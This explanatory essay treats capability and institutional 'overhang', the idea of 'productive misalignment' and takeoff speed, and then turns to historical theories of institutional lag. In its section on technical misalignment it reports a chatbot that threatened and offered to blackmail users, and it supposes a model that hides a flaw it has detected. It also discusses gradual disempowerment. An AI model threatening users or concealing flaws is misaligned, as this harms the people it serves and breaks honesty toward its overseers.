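# Civilizational overhang and productive misalignment: what happens when AI capability runs ahead of institutions

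## What is meant by overhang, misalignment and takeoff

Civilizational overhang is a gap between what a technology can already do, or what people already demand, and what a society's institutions can absorb. Productive misalignment is the claim that a poor fit between AI systems and the society around them can do some good, because it pushes people to reform their institutions or to notice things they overlook under existing norms. Neither phrase is an established term with an agreed source. People were asking before AI whether institutions that fall behind a technology catch up unaided, whether they need a shock first, and how much harm the delay does.

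A case from mathematics shows such a gap. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, instead of a conventional paper. A day later two organisations from the Lean community, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis as correct, according to the International Business Times's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard was delighted, but noted that no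 human yet fully understood the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, as set out in the International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Those rules fit a paper that other people can read and argue about. They fit 17 million lines of code rather badly. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", and of the prize itself, "We haven't decided", in remarks to the BBC that appear in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

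Some institutions were ready. The checkers needed only a day because they had the software and a formal statement of the hypothesis to compare the proof against. Institutional readiness (the ability of laws, agencies, firms, schools and norms to use a capability well and limit its harm) can therefore be high in one part of a profession and low in another. Absorption is the process by which institutions change until they can use and govern a new capability. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematician describes part of this process as digesting an AI proof, which means working out why it holds and extending it to new settings. People still have to do this.

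### Three senses of overhang

An overhang is a stock that builds up when one thing grows faster than another can use it, as grain piles up at a port when harvests exceed what the ships can carry. Its size is easy to misjudge from the rate of improvement alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability stands at 10 and doubles every year, while institutions can handle 8 and add 4 a year. After three years capability is at 80 and institutions are at 20. Institutions can handle more than twice as much as before, but the gap has grown from 2 to 60. If both had added 4 a year, the gap would have stayed at 2.

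*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes both points about the capacity to control AI: institutions may improve and still fall behind, and keeping pace does not protect anyone if the safeguards were too weak at the start. It adds that the two sides need fixed and commensurate scales, a condition missing from the example with invented numbers. No obvious unit measures both a model's skill at proof and a journal's ability to referee, so most claims of an overhang between AI and society are judgements rather than measurements.

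Writers use the word for three different stocks.

Compute overhang, also called hardware overhang, exists when more computing power is available than current AI systems use. Developers lack either a method that can exploit the rest or permission to use it. A new method or a lifted limit would allow a sudden jump in what AI can do, so the idea matters in arguments over how fast AI will advance.

Another stock is capability that people cannot yet use or govern. David Timis, in the Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026), describes a period in which AI models can execute complex tasks while businesses, schools and regulators lack the safeguards and the plans to make use of them. This description combines a shortfall in safeguards with a shortfall in use, and either can occur without the other. Students already use language models heavily to write essays, but schools lack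 a way to ensure that they still learn. The Riemann proof is closer to the reverse, since the checking went smoothly but mathematicians cannot yet do much with the argument. Governments have a similar problem. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* treats the episode as evidence that capability is outrunning the institutions meant to "govern, absorb or even understand" it.

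The philosopher Benjamin Bratton divides this stock differently in "After Alignment", a 2023 lecture published by his research programme, Antikythera. An application overhang is what AI can do but society has trouble integrating. An epistemic overhang, a term from the Antikythera researchers Darren Zhu, Will Freudenheim and Imran Sekalala, is what AI can discover but human science has trouble modelling or accepting. A correct proof that nobody understands is a clear example of an epistemic overhang.

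The last of the three stocks is unmet social demand rather than anything technical. Pressure builds when people want something that their institutions do not supply. This can happen without any new technology, as when people press for a vote or a pension, but AI can add to the pressure. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics, a protest body of mathematicians, declared in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies "urgently require democratic oversight". The association already had more than 1,000 members, according to the French article *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. No mathematical institution has the power to provide the kind of oversight it was asking for.

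Civilizational overhang covers ungoverned or unused capability and unmet demand. Compute overhang can lead to it. Idle chips put no strain on schools or courts until somebody finds a way to use them, and then the strain may arrive all at once.

### Technical misalignment and social mismatch

The meaning of "misalignment" varies just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. That definition is reasonable, but it covers very different problems.

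Technical misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. The same report has a small example. An early version of a leading chatbot occasionally threatened the people who used it, and one user reported a message in which it offered to blackmail, hack and ruin them. The developer had not asked for this and neither had the user. (Whether a chatbot has "goals" in any rich sense is open to doubt. The label requires only that its behaviour ran against what everyone involved had intended.)

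Social mismatch is a poor fit between an AI system and the norms or institutions around it, whether or not the system does what its developers intended. For example, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By all accounts the model did what OpenAI wanted, but mathematicians objected. An independent advisory group had asked AI firms in September to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI went ahead. The number theorist Frank Calegari found some outstanding ideas in the papers, but also found them badly written and in breach of the profession's rules on crediting earlier work, according to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*. In an anecdote from Information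 Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one senior mathematician said that a paper on one of his favourite problems "would have gone straight into the bin" at a journal.

Some of the manuscripts were also wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. The errors look more like a failure of skill than of obedience. It would be a failure of obedience if a model detected a flaw and hid it.

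An earlier paper, *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), draws a similar distinction. Direct alignment concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, while social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups, including harm to outsiders. Better engineering addresses the direct problem. The social problem usually comes from a conflict between what one party wants and what is good for the group, so it calls for governance, both by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and by writing new norms for the systems themselves.

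Other work supports keeping the two apart. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship among the AI agent, the user, the developer and society, and the failures it lists include technology that benefits its developer while undermining valuable institutions. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses the familiar case of a recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, and may feed addiction or polarisation in doing so. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) mainly argues that success at one level does not carry over to the next, so even a successfully aligned system can cause harm once it interacts with other systems and institutions.

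The categories overlap. The threatening chatbot was technically misaligned and also broke ordinary norms about how to treat people. But a system that refused its developer's order to falsify safety records would be technically misaligned while complying with the law.

### What productive misalignment claims

Productive misalignment is the idea that when an AI system fits badly with the social norms around it, people may end up with better institutions or a better understanding of what the old norms were for. The idea doesn't imply that disobedient AI is good. If a chatbot threatens its users, that might frighten a company into testing more carefully, and one can welcome the testing without wanting more threats.

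The claim comes in three strengths, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

- *The weak claim:* a gap can sometimes prompt reform.
- *The necessity claim:* reform needs a gap, and does not happen without one.
- *The deliberate claim:* people should leave a gap open, or widen it, on purpose.

The weak claim needs only one good case, but the case has to show that the gap caused the reform and that the reform was an improvement. Mathematics in late 2026 offers some possible cases. After OpenAI's release, Calegari proposed that mathematicians judge every paper as if its authors had used AI, that journals give more weight to ideas and exposition, and that hiring committees rely less on publication lists. So far these are only proposals. The preprint server arXiv did change a rule, by capping the number of papers that one person may submit. *How can research platforms deal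 with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) places this decision in the context of a surge of low-quality AI-assisted work. The cap limits submissions but doesn't help anyone read the papers that get through, so I would count it as coping rather than the reform that is still to come.

The necessity claim is much easier to refute. One institution that acted before any serious gap had opened would disprove the strict version, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that institutions can anticipate a risk and restrict a dangerous deployment before the harm spreads. A defender can reply that only deep reforms need a gap. That may be true, but it is hard to test unless someone specifies beforehand which reforms count as deep.

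The deliberate claim does not follow from either of the others. Even if every reform needed a gap, the gaps that open on their own might be enough. Anyone who wants to widen one has to show that the gains outweigh the harm to the people who live through it, and that nothing less harmful would have prompted the reform. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks of any AI system whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed. Those questions apply with more force to a deliberate mismatch. The gap could also disable the institutions that would have to respond to it. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) calls this "bidirectional misalignment", in which overloaded institutions cannot govern AI and badly governed AI overloads them further.

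Bratton's lecture takes a friendlier view of overhang. He says epistemic overhangs are "not pathologies" and proposes a two-way alignment, in which AI adapts to culture and culture adapts to what AI reveals.

Several other terms have overlapping meanings. "Reverse Alignment", in RadicalxChange's *on reverse alignment*, is the idea that a technology's promised gains appear only once the organisations around it adapt, which is close to absorption. "Structural misalignment", in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), arises when one part of the AI economy, such as finance or infrastructure, creates demands that the other parts cannot absorb, support or govern. "Culture overhang" is less closely related than its name suggests. In the forum post *is there a culture overhang*, it refers to the possibility that AI trained on human culture will catch up with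 that culture quickly and then slow down.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. A fast takeoff takes weeks or months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Takeoff differs from diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. A model can improve sharply in a month while most firms carry on as before. Timis recalls that, because organisations had to change first, computers did not show up in productivity statistics until some fifteen years after the economist Robert Solow remarked on their absence in 1987.

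Faster AI progress widens the overhang and can also make it harder to adjust to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines what would happen if AI progress became self-accelerating and compressed generations of progress into a short period. The costs of moving workers between jobs plausibly rise with the speed of the change. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag. Political elites might also temporarily gain much more power and use it to capture institutions. This possibility seriously complicates the weak claim, because such a gap could prompt plenty of reform in the wrong direction.

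A fast takeoff and a social breakdown are different events. Timis cites a 14% probability of "extremely rapid acceleration", from research by the Forecasting Research Institute, and compares it to boarding an aircraft with a 14% chance of crashing. This comparison treats the probability of rapid progress as if it were the probability of a breakdown. How likely rapid progress is to cause a breakdown depends on how much change institutions can absorb in the time they have.

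A slow takeoff is not necessarily safe either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements can erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, because AI gradually replaces the human labour and thought on which controls such as voting and consumer choice depend. Slow change gives institutions longer to respond, but it may also come without a warning shot, a limited AI accident or attack that alerts people to a larger danger. Institutions may then have no particular event to prompt them to act.

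## Theories of technology outrunning institutions, 1922 to 2002

In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn gave the gap between technology and institutions its best-known early name, cultural lag. He argued that in modern times material culture (tools, machines, buildings and goods) usually changes first, and adaptive culture (the laws, customs and habits through which people adjust to material conditions) follows after a delay. During the delay, people suffer because old rules govern new conditions. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes this interval as "a period of disequilibrium".

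Ogburn thought that only part of culture trails behind machines. He excluded art and much of religion, which serve purposes of their own. He also allowed that some lags are too short to matter, so the length of a given lag and the harm it did have to be measured.

### Industrial accidents and late laws

His main example was compensation for injuries at work. Under the older common law, an injured worker could sue but had to show that the employer was at fault. Even then, the employer could escape liability by arguing that a fellow worker had caused the accident, that the victim had been careless, or that the victim had freely taken a job with that danger. These rules made some sense in a small workshop, where a few people used hand tools and could see the risks.

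Powered machinery and the railways made accidents more frequent and more severe, and many had no obvious culprit, as when a belt snapped or a tired man slipped. The law did not change, so an injured worker or a dead worker's widow still had to sue the employer or go without compensation.

Under compensation laws, an injured worker received a set payment regardless of who was at fault, and the employer insured against the cost. Most American states passed such laws in the decade after 1910. Counting from around 1870, when machinery was already injuring large numbers of workers, the lag was roughly forty years.

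The length of the American lag depends on the starting date. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, and if the lag is measured from when there was a working remedy to copy, it falls to under thirty years. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that the machines themselves determined the length of the delay, because Germany and the United States were industrialising with broadly similar equipment and Germany acted a generation earlier.

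Ogburn argued that some institutions change slowly because a custom adapted to industry may also be tied to something else that has not changed. His example was the position of women, which depended on both industrial conditions and the family. Because industry changed and the family did not, the position of women changed more slowly than industrial change alone would suggest. Groups also attach moral approval to familiar ways of doing things, and will defend a rule after it has lost its original use. A 1924 review of his book, *Social Change*, lists compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws among the adjustments that eventually caught up with the move from farm to factory.

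Ogburn expected the problem to grow. Each invention adds to the stock from which people can make further inventions, so material culture tends to accelerate. If institutions do not speed up as well, new lags open before the old ones close.

The usual objection is to the word "lag" itself, because it assumes that the law must adapt to technology. Legislators could also have changed the technology and how it was used, by requiring guards on the machines or shorter shifts. The compensation laws did encourage such changes, because an employer who pays for every injury has a reason to prevent injuries.

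LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology governs social structures, from soft determinism, in which technology drives progress but people may still decide the social outcome. Ogburn fits the soft version better. He said that people could shape material culture to suit their ideals, and that societies can live with many combinations of tools and customs. This answers the charge of determinism but makes lag harder to measure, because if many combinations are workable, someone has to judge which of them counts as a maladjustment. Almost anyone would call it a harm if a person's hand was crushed and they received no compensation. Other supposed lags are much more open to dispute, and people who say "the law is behind" in those cases may mean only that they want a different law.

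### Why some gap is unavoidable

Ogburn's account leaves open the possibility that faster legislatures could eliminate the lag. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge gave a reason to think they could not. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they do, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as he put it in a sentence quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). He called this the dilemma of control. In his example, manufacturers and governments could still have changed the car's design and use without much trouble in 1908, but no one could have predicted the air pollution that would give them a reason to.

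Collingridge's dilemma is about ignorance as well as delay. Even a legislature that could pass a statute overnight would not know, in a technology's early years, which statute to pass. The same 2018 article leaves this out when it treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the "pacing problem", the complaint that law moves more slowly than technology.

A calculation with invented numbers separates the two problems. Suppose a harmful effect becomes visible only after 10 years of wide use, a law then takes 2 years to pass, and each year of use adds half a year to the time needed to replace equipment and habits. The technology is in use for 12 years before the law passes, which adds 6 years of replacement, so the gap lasts 18 years. If the law passed instantly, the gap would still last 15 years, because 10 years of use adds 5 years of replacement. To shorten it further, people would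 have to learn about the effect sooner or keep the technology easier to change.

Controlling a technology late in its development is difficult for political as well as physical reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes much of this difficulty to the "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. In a town that has grown up around car commuting, many people belong to such a constituency, and most of them do not work for a car company.

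The dilemma applies more to some effects than to others. A drug trial lets a regulator observe a few thousand patients before millions take the drug, so many side effects can be found before wide use. A trial of a hundred cars would have revealed some mechanical faults, but not the effects of cars on suburbs or smog. When an effect appears only because a great many people use a technology at once, some gap is unavoidable because the evidence can't exist before the use.

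Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argues that people should accept their ignorance and prefer decisions they can reverse or correct later, rather than count on better forecasting to solve the problem. The advice is sound but limited, since a decision that a ministry can reverse may be irreversible for a family that has moved house because of it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, accordingly read him alongside more recent concerns about accountability and public engagement.

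His argument bears on the deliberate claim, that people should leave a gap open on purpose to prompt reform. While the gap is open, firms invest in the technology and households rearrange their lives around it, so the eventual reform may be harder to carry out than an early and imperfect one would have been.

### Crash, then reform

The economist Carlota Perez was more hopeful. In a 2002 book she divided the industrial era into five technological revolutions, which began with mechanised cotton spinning in 1771, steam railways in 1829, steel and electricity in 1875, mass-produced cars in 1908 and the microprocessor in 1971. Each starts with an installation period, when financiers invest heavily in the new technology and builders construct more infrastructure than anyone can yet use profitably, until the boom ends in a crash. Inequality grows during this period, while institutions still suit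 the previous revolution.

After the crash, governments change the rules in what Perez calls the turning point. In the deployment period that follows, firms that make and sell things replace speculators as the main investors, and the technology spreads widely, sometimes in a golden age of growth. Her clearest case is the crash of 1929. American factories could make more cars and refrigerators than people could afford to buy. The New Deal and the post-war welfare states then supported the mass incomes that mass production needed. Perez recalls that she and her colleagues had suspected for years that long upswings depended on a shift "from mismatch to match" between a technological revolution and its institutions.

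This is an early and fairly strong form of the claim that a mismatch can be productive. The crash discredits the people who did well under the old rules and so weakens their resistance. Buteau's *Lessons from Carlota Perez* quotes an interview in which Perez says the crash must be bad enough that nobody still believes in growth led by the stock market. Popular versions make the claim stronger still. Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026) says that a crash and an institutional crisis "force governments to regulate".

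The fifth revolution was the only one still under way when Perez wrote, so it tests whether her scheme can predict reform. Her book suggested that the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000, was the turning point, after which deployment should have begun. But in March 2019, Stratechery reports, she likened the present to the 1930s and wrote that "we have not yet had a golden age". By then she had extended the turning point to include the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which made it at least nineteen years long, much longer than any of the previous four.

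Perez can reply that she never promised a golden age. In the same message she said that the new technologies were "there to be shaped", which makes deployment an opportunity that governments may miss. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the prediction. Reformers can then use the scheme to judge when they have a good opportunity, but not how likely they are to succeed.

Perez also chose the revolutions in hindsight, and a revolution whose golden age has not arrived can always be counted as unfinished. A fairer test would list every large technological boom and crash in advance, fix a deadline and a definition of reform, and count the failures as well as the successes. Some reforms also came far from any of her turning points, including the American accident laws of 1910 to 1920 and the Federal Reserve, which Congress created in 1913 after a banking panic in 1907. Her scheme usefully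 describes how reform happened in some revolutions, above all after 1929, but it doesn't show that a mismatch will produce reform or that reform has to wait for a crash.

### Forty years to electrify the factory

Factory electrification is a better-documented case of slow absorption, but it fits her sequence awkwardly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why a wave of inventions in computing and communications had done so little for measured productivity, and he found a precedent in electric power. The light bulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of homes used electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to figures from his article as cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

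Most factories ran on steam, which determined their layout. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a central engine turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole overhead system turned all day however few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop work throughout the building.

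When manufacturers first bought electric motors, they used them to replace the engines that turned their overhead shafts and left the rest of the factory unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and pulleys. Manufacturers later gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. The overhead shafts disappeared only with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor.

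The larger gains came from changes that removing the shafts made possible. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe lighter single-storey buildings, machines placed in the order of the work, and repairs that no longer stopped the whole plant. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

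David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the old factories, which still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam plant would have lost money by tearing it down, so waiting was often sensible. Ogburn's vocabulary is misleading here, because a delay can be long even when nobody has failed to adapt. Institutions did affect the price of power. Changes in the law let electricity companies largely escape regulation by town governments and build regional networks under state regulators, and electricity rates fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917.

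The productivity surge did not need a crash first, since it came before 1929, in a decade that Perez counts as the speculative installation of mass production. David and Wright treat Henry Ford's assembly line as part of electrification, which makes the surge the long-delayed result of an older technology. If the same decade can count as either installation or deployment, the stages are too loosely defined to settle whether crashes are necessary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since used electrification to argue that AI will also take decades to spread through the economy.

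Workers did share in the gains this time. Relative to the general price level, industrial hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. But David and Wright attribute the rise mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the war interrupted and Congress then shut off. They regard this history as largely independent of electric power, so the institutional change that helped raise pay was not a response to the technology. It also harmed the Europeans it kept out, who had been arriving at a rate of more than a million a year before 1914.

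### Who paid while wages stood still

Britain's industrial revolution had a much harsher period, when wages lagged far behind output. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English workers who stayed poor while manufacturers grew rich. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, checked this pattern against modern estimates and found it broadly right. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose 46% and the average real wage rose 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and the real wage rose 123%.

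His annual growth rates locate the pause more exactly.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The missing money went to the owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

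Allen explains this with a growth model in which output is *Y* = *f*(*AL*, *K*, *T*), where *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *T* is land and *A* measures how effective technology makes each worker. The important assumption is that capital and labour were poor substitutes. He puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2 in 1810, so a 10% change in their relative price would shift the ratio in which firms used them by only about 2%. When inventions raised *A*, the economy therefore needed much more capital to use them, including mills, machines, and houses and streets for a growing urban population. Capital was scarce, so its owners could earn a higher return.

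The same scarcity eventually cured itself. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come out of profits and rents:

*I* = (*s*<sub>K</sub>*φ*<sub>K</sub> + *s*<sub>T</sub>*φ*<sub>T</sub>)*Y*

Here *φ*<sub>K</sub> and *φ*<sub>T</sub> are the shares of profits and rents in national income, and *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>T</sub> are the fractions that capitalists and landowners saved, which Allen estimates at about 0.20 and 0.14. If profits rise from 20% to 40% of national income, saving out of profits rises from about 4% to 8% of national income, and capital accumulates faster. By the middle of the century, capital had caught up with the technology, and from then on wages rose along with productivity.

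The model contains no reforms, trade unions or factory inspectors, yet it reproduces the two phases and the date of the switch between them, which Allen had not built in. This counts against citing the industrial revolution as proof that a gap leads to reform and reform leads to shared gains. It is weaker evidence that reform did nothing, because a model of average wages does not measure the effects of taking small children out of the mills or giving a town drains. Allen notes that the urban environment suffered because cities "were built on the cheap".

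He also argues that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, because income had to shift towards property owners before they would save enough. This follows within the model, but in practice it holds only if there was no other source of investment, such as a state that taxed the rich and built the houses and sewers itself. It is doubtful that the British state of 1810 could have done that, but this is a question about institutions, which the model does not address.

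Other economic historians dispute how large the pause was. Gregory Clark argues that workers did better and output grew more slowly than Allen's sources suggest. Allen replies that even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. The ITIF (2020), an American think tank that generally favours new technology, cites newer estimates by Nicholas Crafts in which wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16% between 1770 and 1820. By those figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly.

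Much of that disagreement comes from the choice of dates. A window from 1770 to 1820 includes thirty years in which, by Allen's own figures, wages grew faster than output, and it ends ten years before the flat period does. Over the same fifty years, Allen's annual rates give a rise of about 12% in wages and 23% in output per worker. That gap of 11 percentage points compares with 4 for Crafts and 34 in Allen's headline comparison. Crafts's estimates shrink the pause, but by less than they appear to from the headline numbers.

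The average also hides how long thirty years is in a working life. Someone who entered a mill at the age of ten in 1800 was forty in 1830, and the average real wage had not changed. The later gains went largely to other people, many of them not yet born. The losses from slow electrification were mostly forgone output and fell on no one in particular. In Ogburn's case, the losses fell on the injured and their families, and a law passed in 1911 did not help a man who had lost an arm in 1885.

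British institutions changed during the pause, at first to the disadvantage of workers. In 1799 and 1800 Parliament passed the Combination Acts, which banned trade unions and stayed in force until 1824. By Perez's dating, the first revolution had just passed its turning point and was entering its golden age, and the Acts made it harder for workers to claim a share of the gains. Industry was one cause of the Acts, but fear of a French-style revolution also had much to do with them. Protective laws came later, with paid factory inspectors in 1833 and a national public health act in 1848. The economic historian Karl Polanyi would describe such laws as part of society defending itself against the market. The people who most needed them had little direct say in them, since even the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote to much of the middle class, left out most working men and all women.

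## Theories of social pressure outrunning institutions, 1944 to 1991

Britain's factory and public health laws belong to what Karl Polanyi, in *The Great Transformation* (1944), called the double movement. Dale's *Social democracy, embeddedness, and decommodification* defines its first half as the "extension of market control over livelihoods" and its second as a counter-movement that arises in response to protect people. In this theory, the stock that builds up is unmet demand for security.

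### Polanyi's double movement

Polanyi thought that labour, land and money differ from ordinary goods because nobody produces them for sale. A mine owner can leave coal in the ground if its price falls too low, but a worker whose wage falls too low still has to eat. A society that lets the market alone set the price of labour therefore makes people's survival depend on that price, and Polanyi did not expect them to accept this.

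He pointed out that Victorian Britain, Bismarck's Prussia, republican France and the Habsburg Empire had very different politics, yet each went through a period of free trade and then passed laws on factories, public health and social insurance. He inferred that these laws were practical responses to similar troubles rather than the work of one political movement. The markets, by contrast, had needed deliberate help from the state. The New York Review of Books stresses his argument that the self-regulating market was a choice, not a natural condition to which economies return.

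The reaction could also be far worse than a factory act. Polanyi's account of the years between the world wars centers on the gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold. A country losing gold was supposed to lower its prices and wages until its exports recovered. By the 1920s many European workers had unions and the vote, and they used both to resist wage cuts. Employers and investors could retaliate by moving their money abroad. Neither side could govern alone, and in several countries fascists ended the deadlock by abolishing parliament and free unions.

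In *Karl Polanyi's The Great Transformation*, Samur treats fascism and socialism as two responses to the same market system. Polanyi hoped for a democratic socialism that would put the market under society's control. The 1929 crash, which Perez treats as the turning point that led to the New Deal, also helped bring Hitler to power.

The double movement is very hard to use as a forecast. If a factory inspector and a fascist militia both count as society protecting itself, almost any reaction confirms the theory. Society is also not a single actor. A tariff on imported grain protects farmers and landowners but makes bread more expensive for factory workers, who also want protection.

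Scholars disagree about who does the protecting in the double movement. Dale mentions one reading in which the double movement is a metaphor for class struggle. In *Karl Polanyi's The Great Transformation*, he says he thinks the counter-movement is best understood as community (the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies's *Gemeinschaft*) reacting against a society of contracts and markets. Dale's reading makes the fascist outcome less surprising, because nationalists and landlords can appeal to community as easily as trade unionists can.

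### Huntington's three ratios

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave more weight to the institutions that have to handle the pressure. In *Political Development and Political Decay*, Huntington (1965) argued that in much of the world political participation was growing much faster than political organisation. He began from Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that the "art of associating together" must improve as fast as equality spreads. He disagreed with the many scholars of development in the 1950s and 1960s who expected economic growth, education and stable democracy to arrive more or less together.

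His 1968 book, *Political Order in Changing Societies*, put the argument into three ratios:

- social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

As people move to cities, learn to read and hear on the radio how others live, a process called social mobilization, they begin to want more. If the economy grows fast enough to meet those wants, they have little to be frustrated about. If it doesn't, some can still get ahead by finding a better job or moving to a richer region, but those who can't are more likely to turn to politics. Whether this produces riots and coups depends on whether parties, courts and legislatures are strong enough to turn demands into bargains and laws. If they are too weak, people press their demands in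 the street or through the army.

Substituting each ratio into the next gives

instability = mobilization ÷ (development × mobility × institutionalization)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mobilization doubles while development rises by half, and the other two quantities stay the same. Instability then rises by a third. To prevent this, institutions would have to become a third stronger over the same period.

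The gap between demands and institutional capacity can grow when measured as a difference but stay the same when measured as a ratio. If demands rise from 10 to 20 while capacity rises from 8 to 16, the shortfall doubles from 2 to 4, but the ratio stays at 1.25. Huntington's arithmetic uses ratios, so it predicts no extra instability, even though a count of the people whose demands go unmet would double. People who claim that AI has widened a gap between capability and institutions seldom specify which measure they mean.

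The ratios are better read as a list of causes than as equations. Nobody has a unit for literacy divided by national income. Economic development also drives mobilization, by drawing people into cities and schools, so it affects both the numerator and the denominator of the first ratio. And Huntington uses age as one test of an institution's strength, so it is partly true by definition that strong institutions survive.

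The link from frustration to action is also doubtful. *Now out of Never* (1991), Timur Kuran's article on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, cites evidence against it, including a study in which the sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly examined hardship and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. Tilly argued more generally that people need organisation and resources before they can revolt, so the people with the most to complain about are often not the ones who rebel.

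The best-known objection is moral. *Political Order in Changing Societies* was controversial when it appeared, during the Vietnam War, because it treated order as an important goal whether the regime was democratic or authoritarian, according to Contemporary Thinkers. Under the third ratio, a government can reduce instability by building up its institutions or by keeping people out of politics. The American civil rights movement raised instability in this sense because it brought into politics people whom Southern states had deliberately excluded. Huntington answered that a country can have order without liberty but not liberty without order. That is a reasonable defence of order as a condition for other goods, but it doesn't justify any particular order, and people shut out of a stable system may do better if it becomes less stable.

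He also grouped the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as countries whose governments really governed. The Soviet Union dissolved 23 years after his book came out.

### Kuran's hidden thresholds

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) offers an explanation of how a government can look unshakeable and then fall within weeks. People who dislike a regime often pretend to support it because opposing it alone is dangerous, a behavior Kuran called preference falsification. Each person mistakes the others' pretense for real support, so even those who want change do not see how much pressure for it exists.

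His evidence includes several failures to foresee revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress it. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France ran out the following April. Early in 1917, weeks before the revolution began in Russia, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see it.

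In Kuran's 1989 model, a person chooses in public between the government, at position 0, and the opposition, at position 1. The choice depends on reputation, because each side can reward its supporters better as it grows, and on integrity, because professing something one does not believe is unpleasant. Kuran leaves out whatever the person might gain from a new regime, reasoning that one individual hardly affects whether the revolution succeeds.

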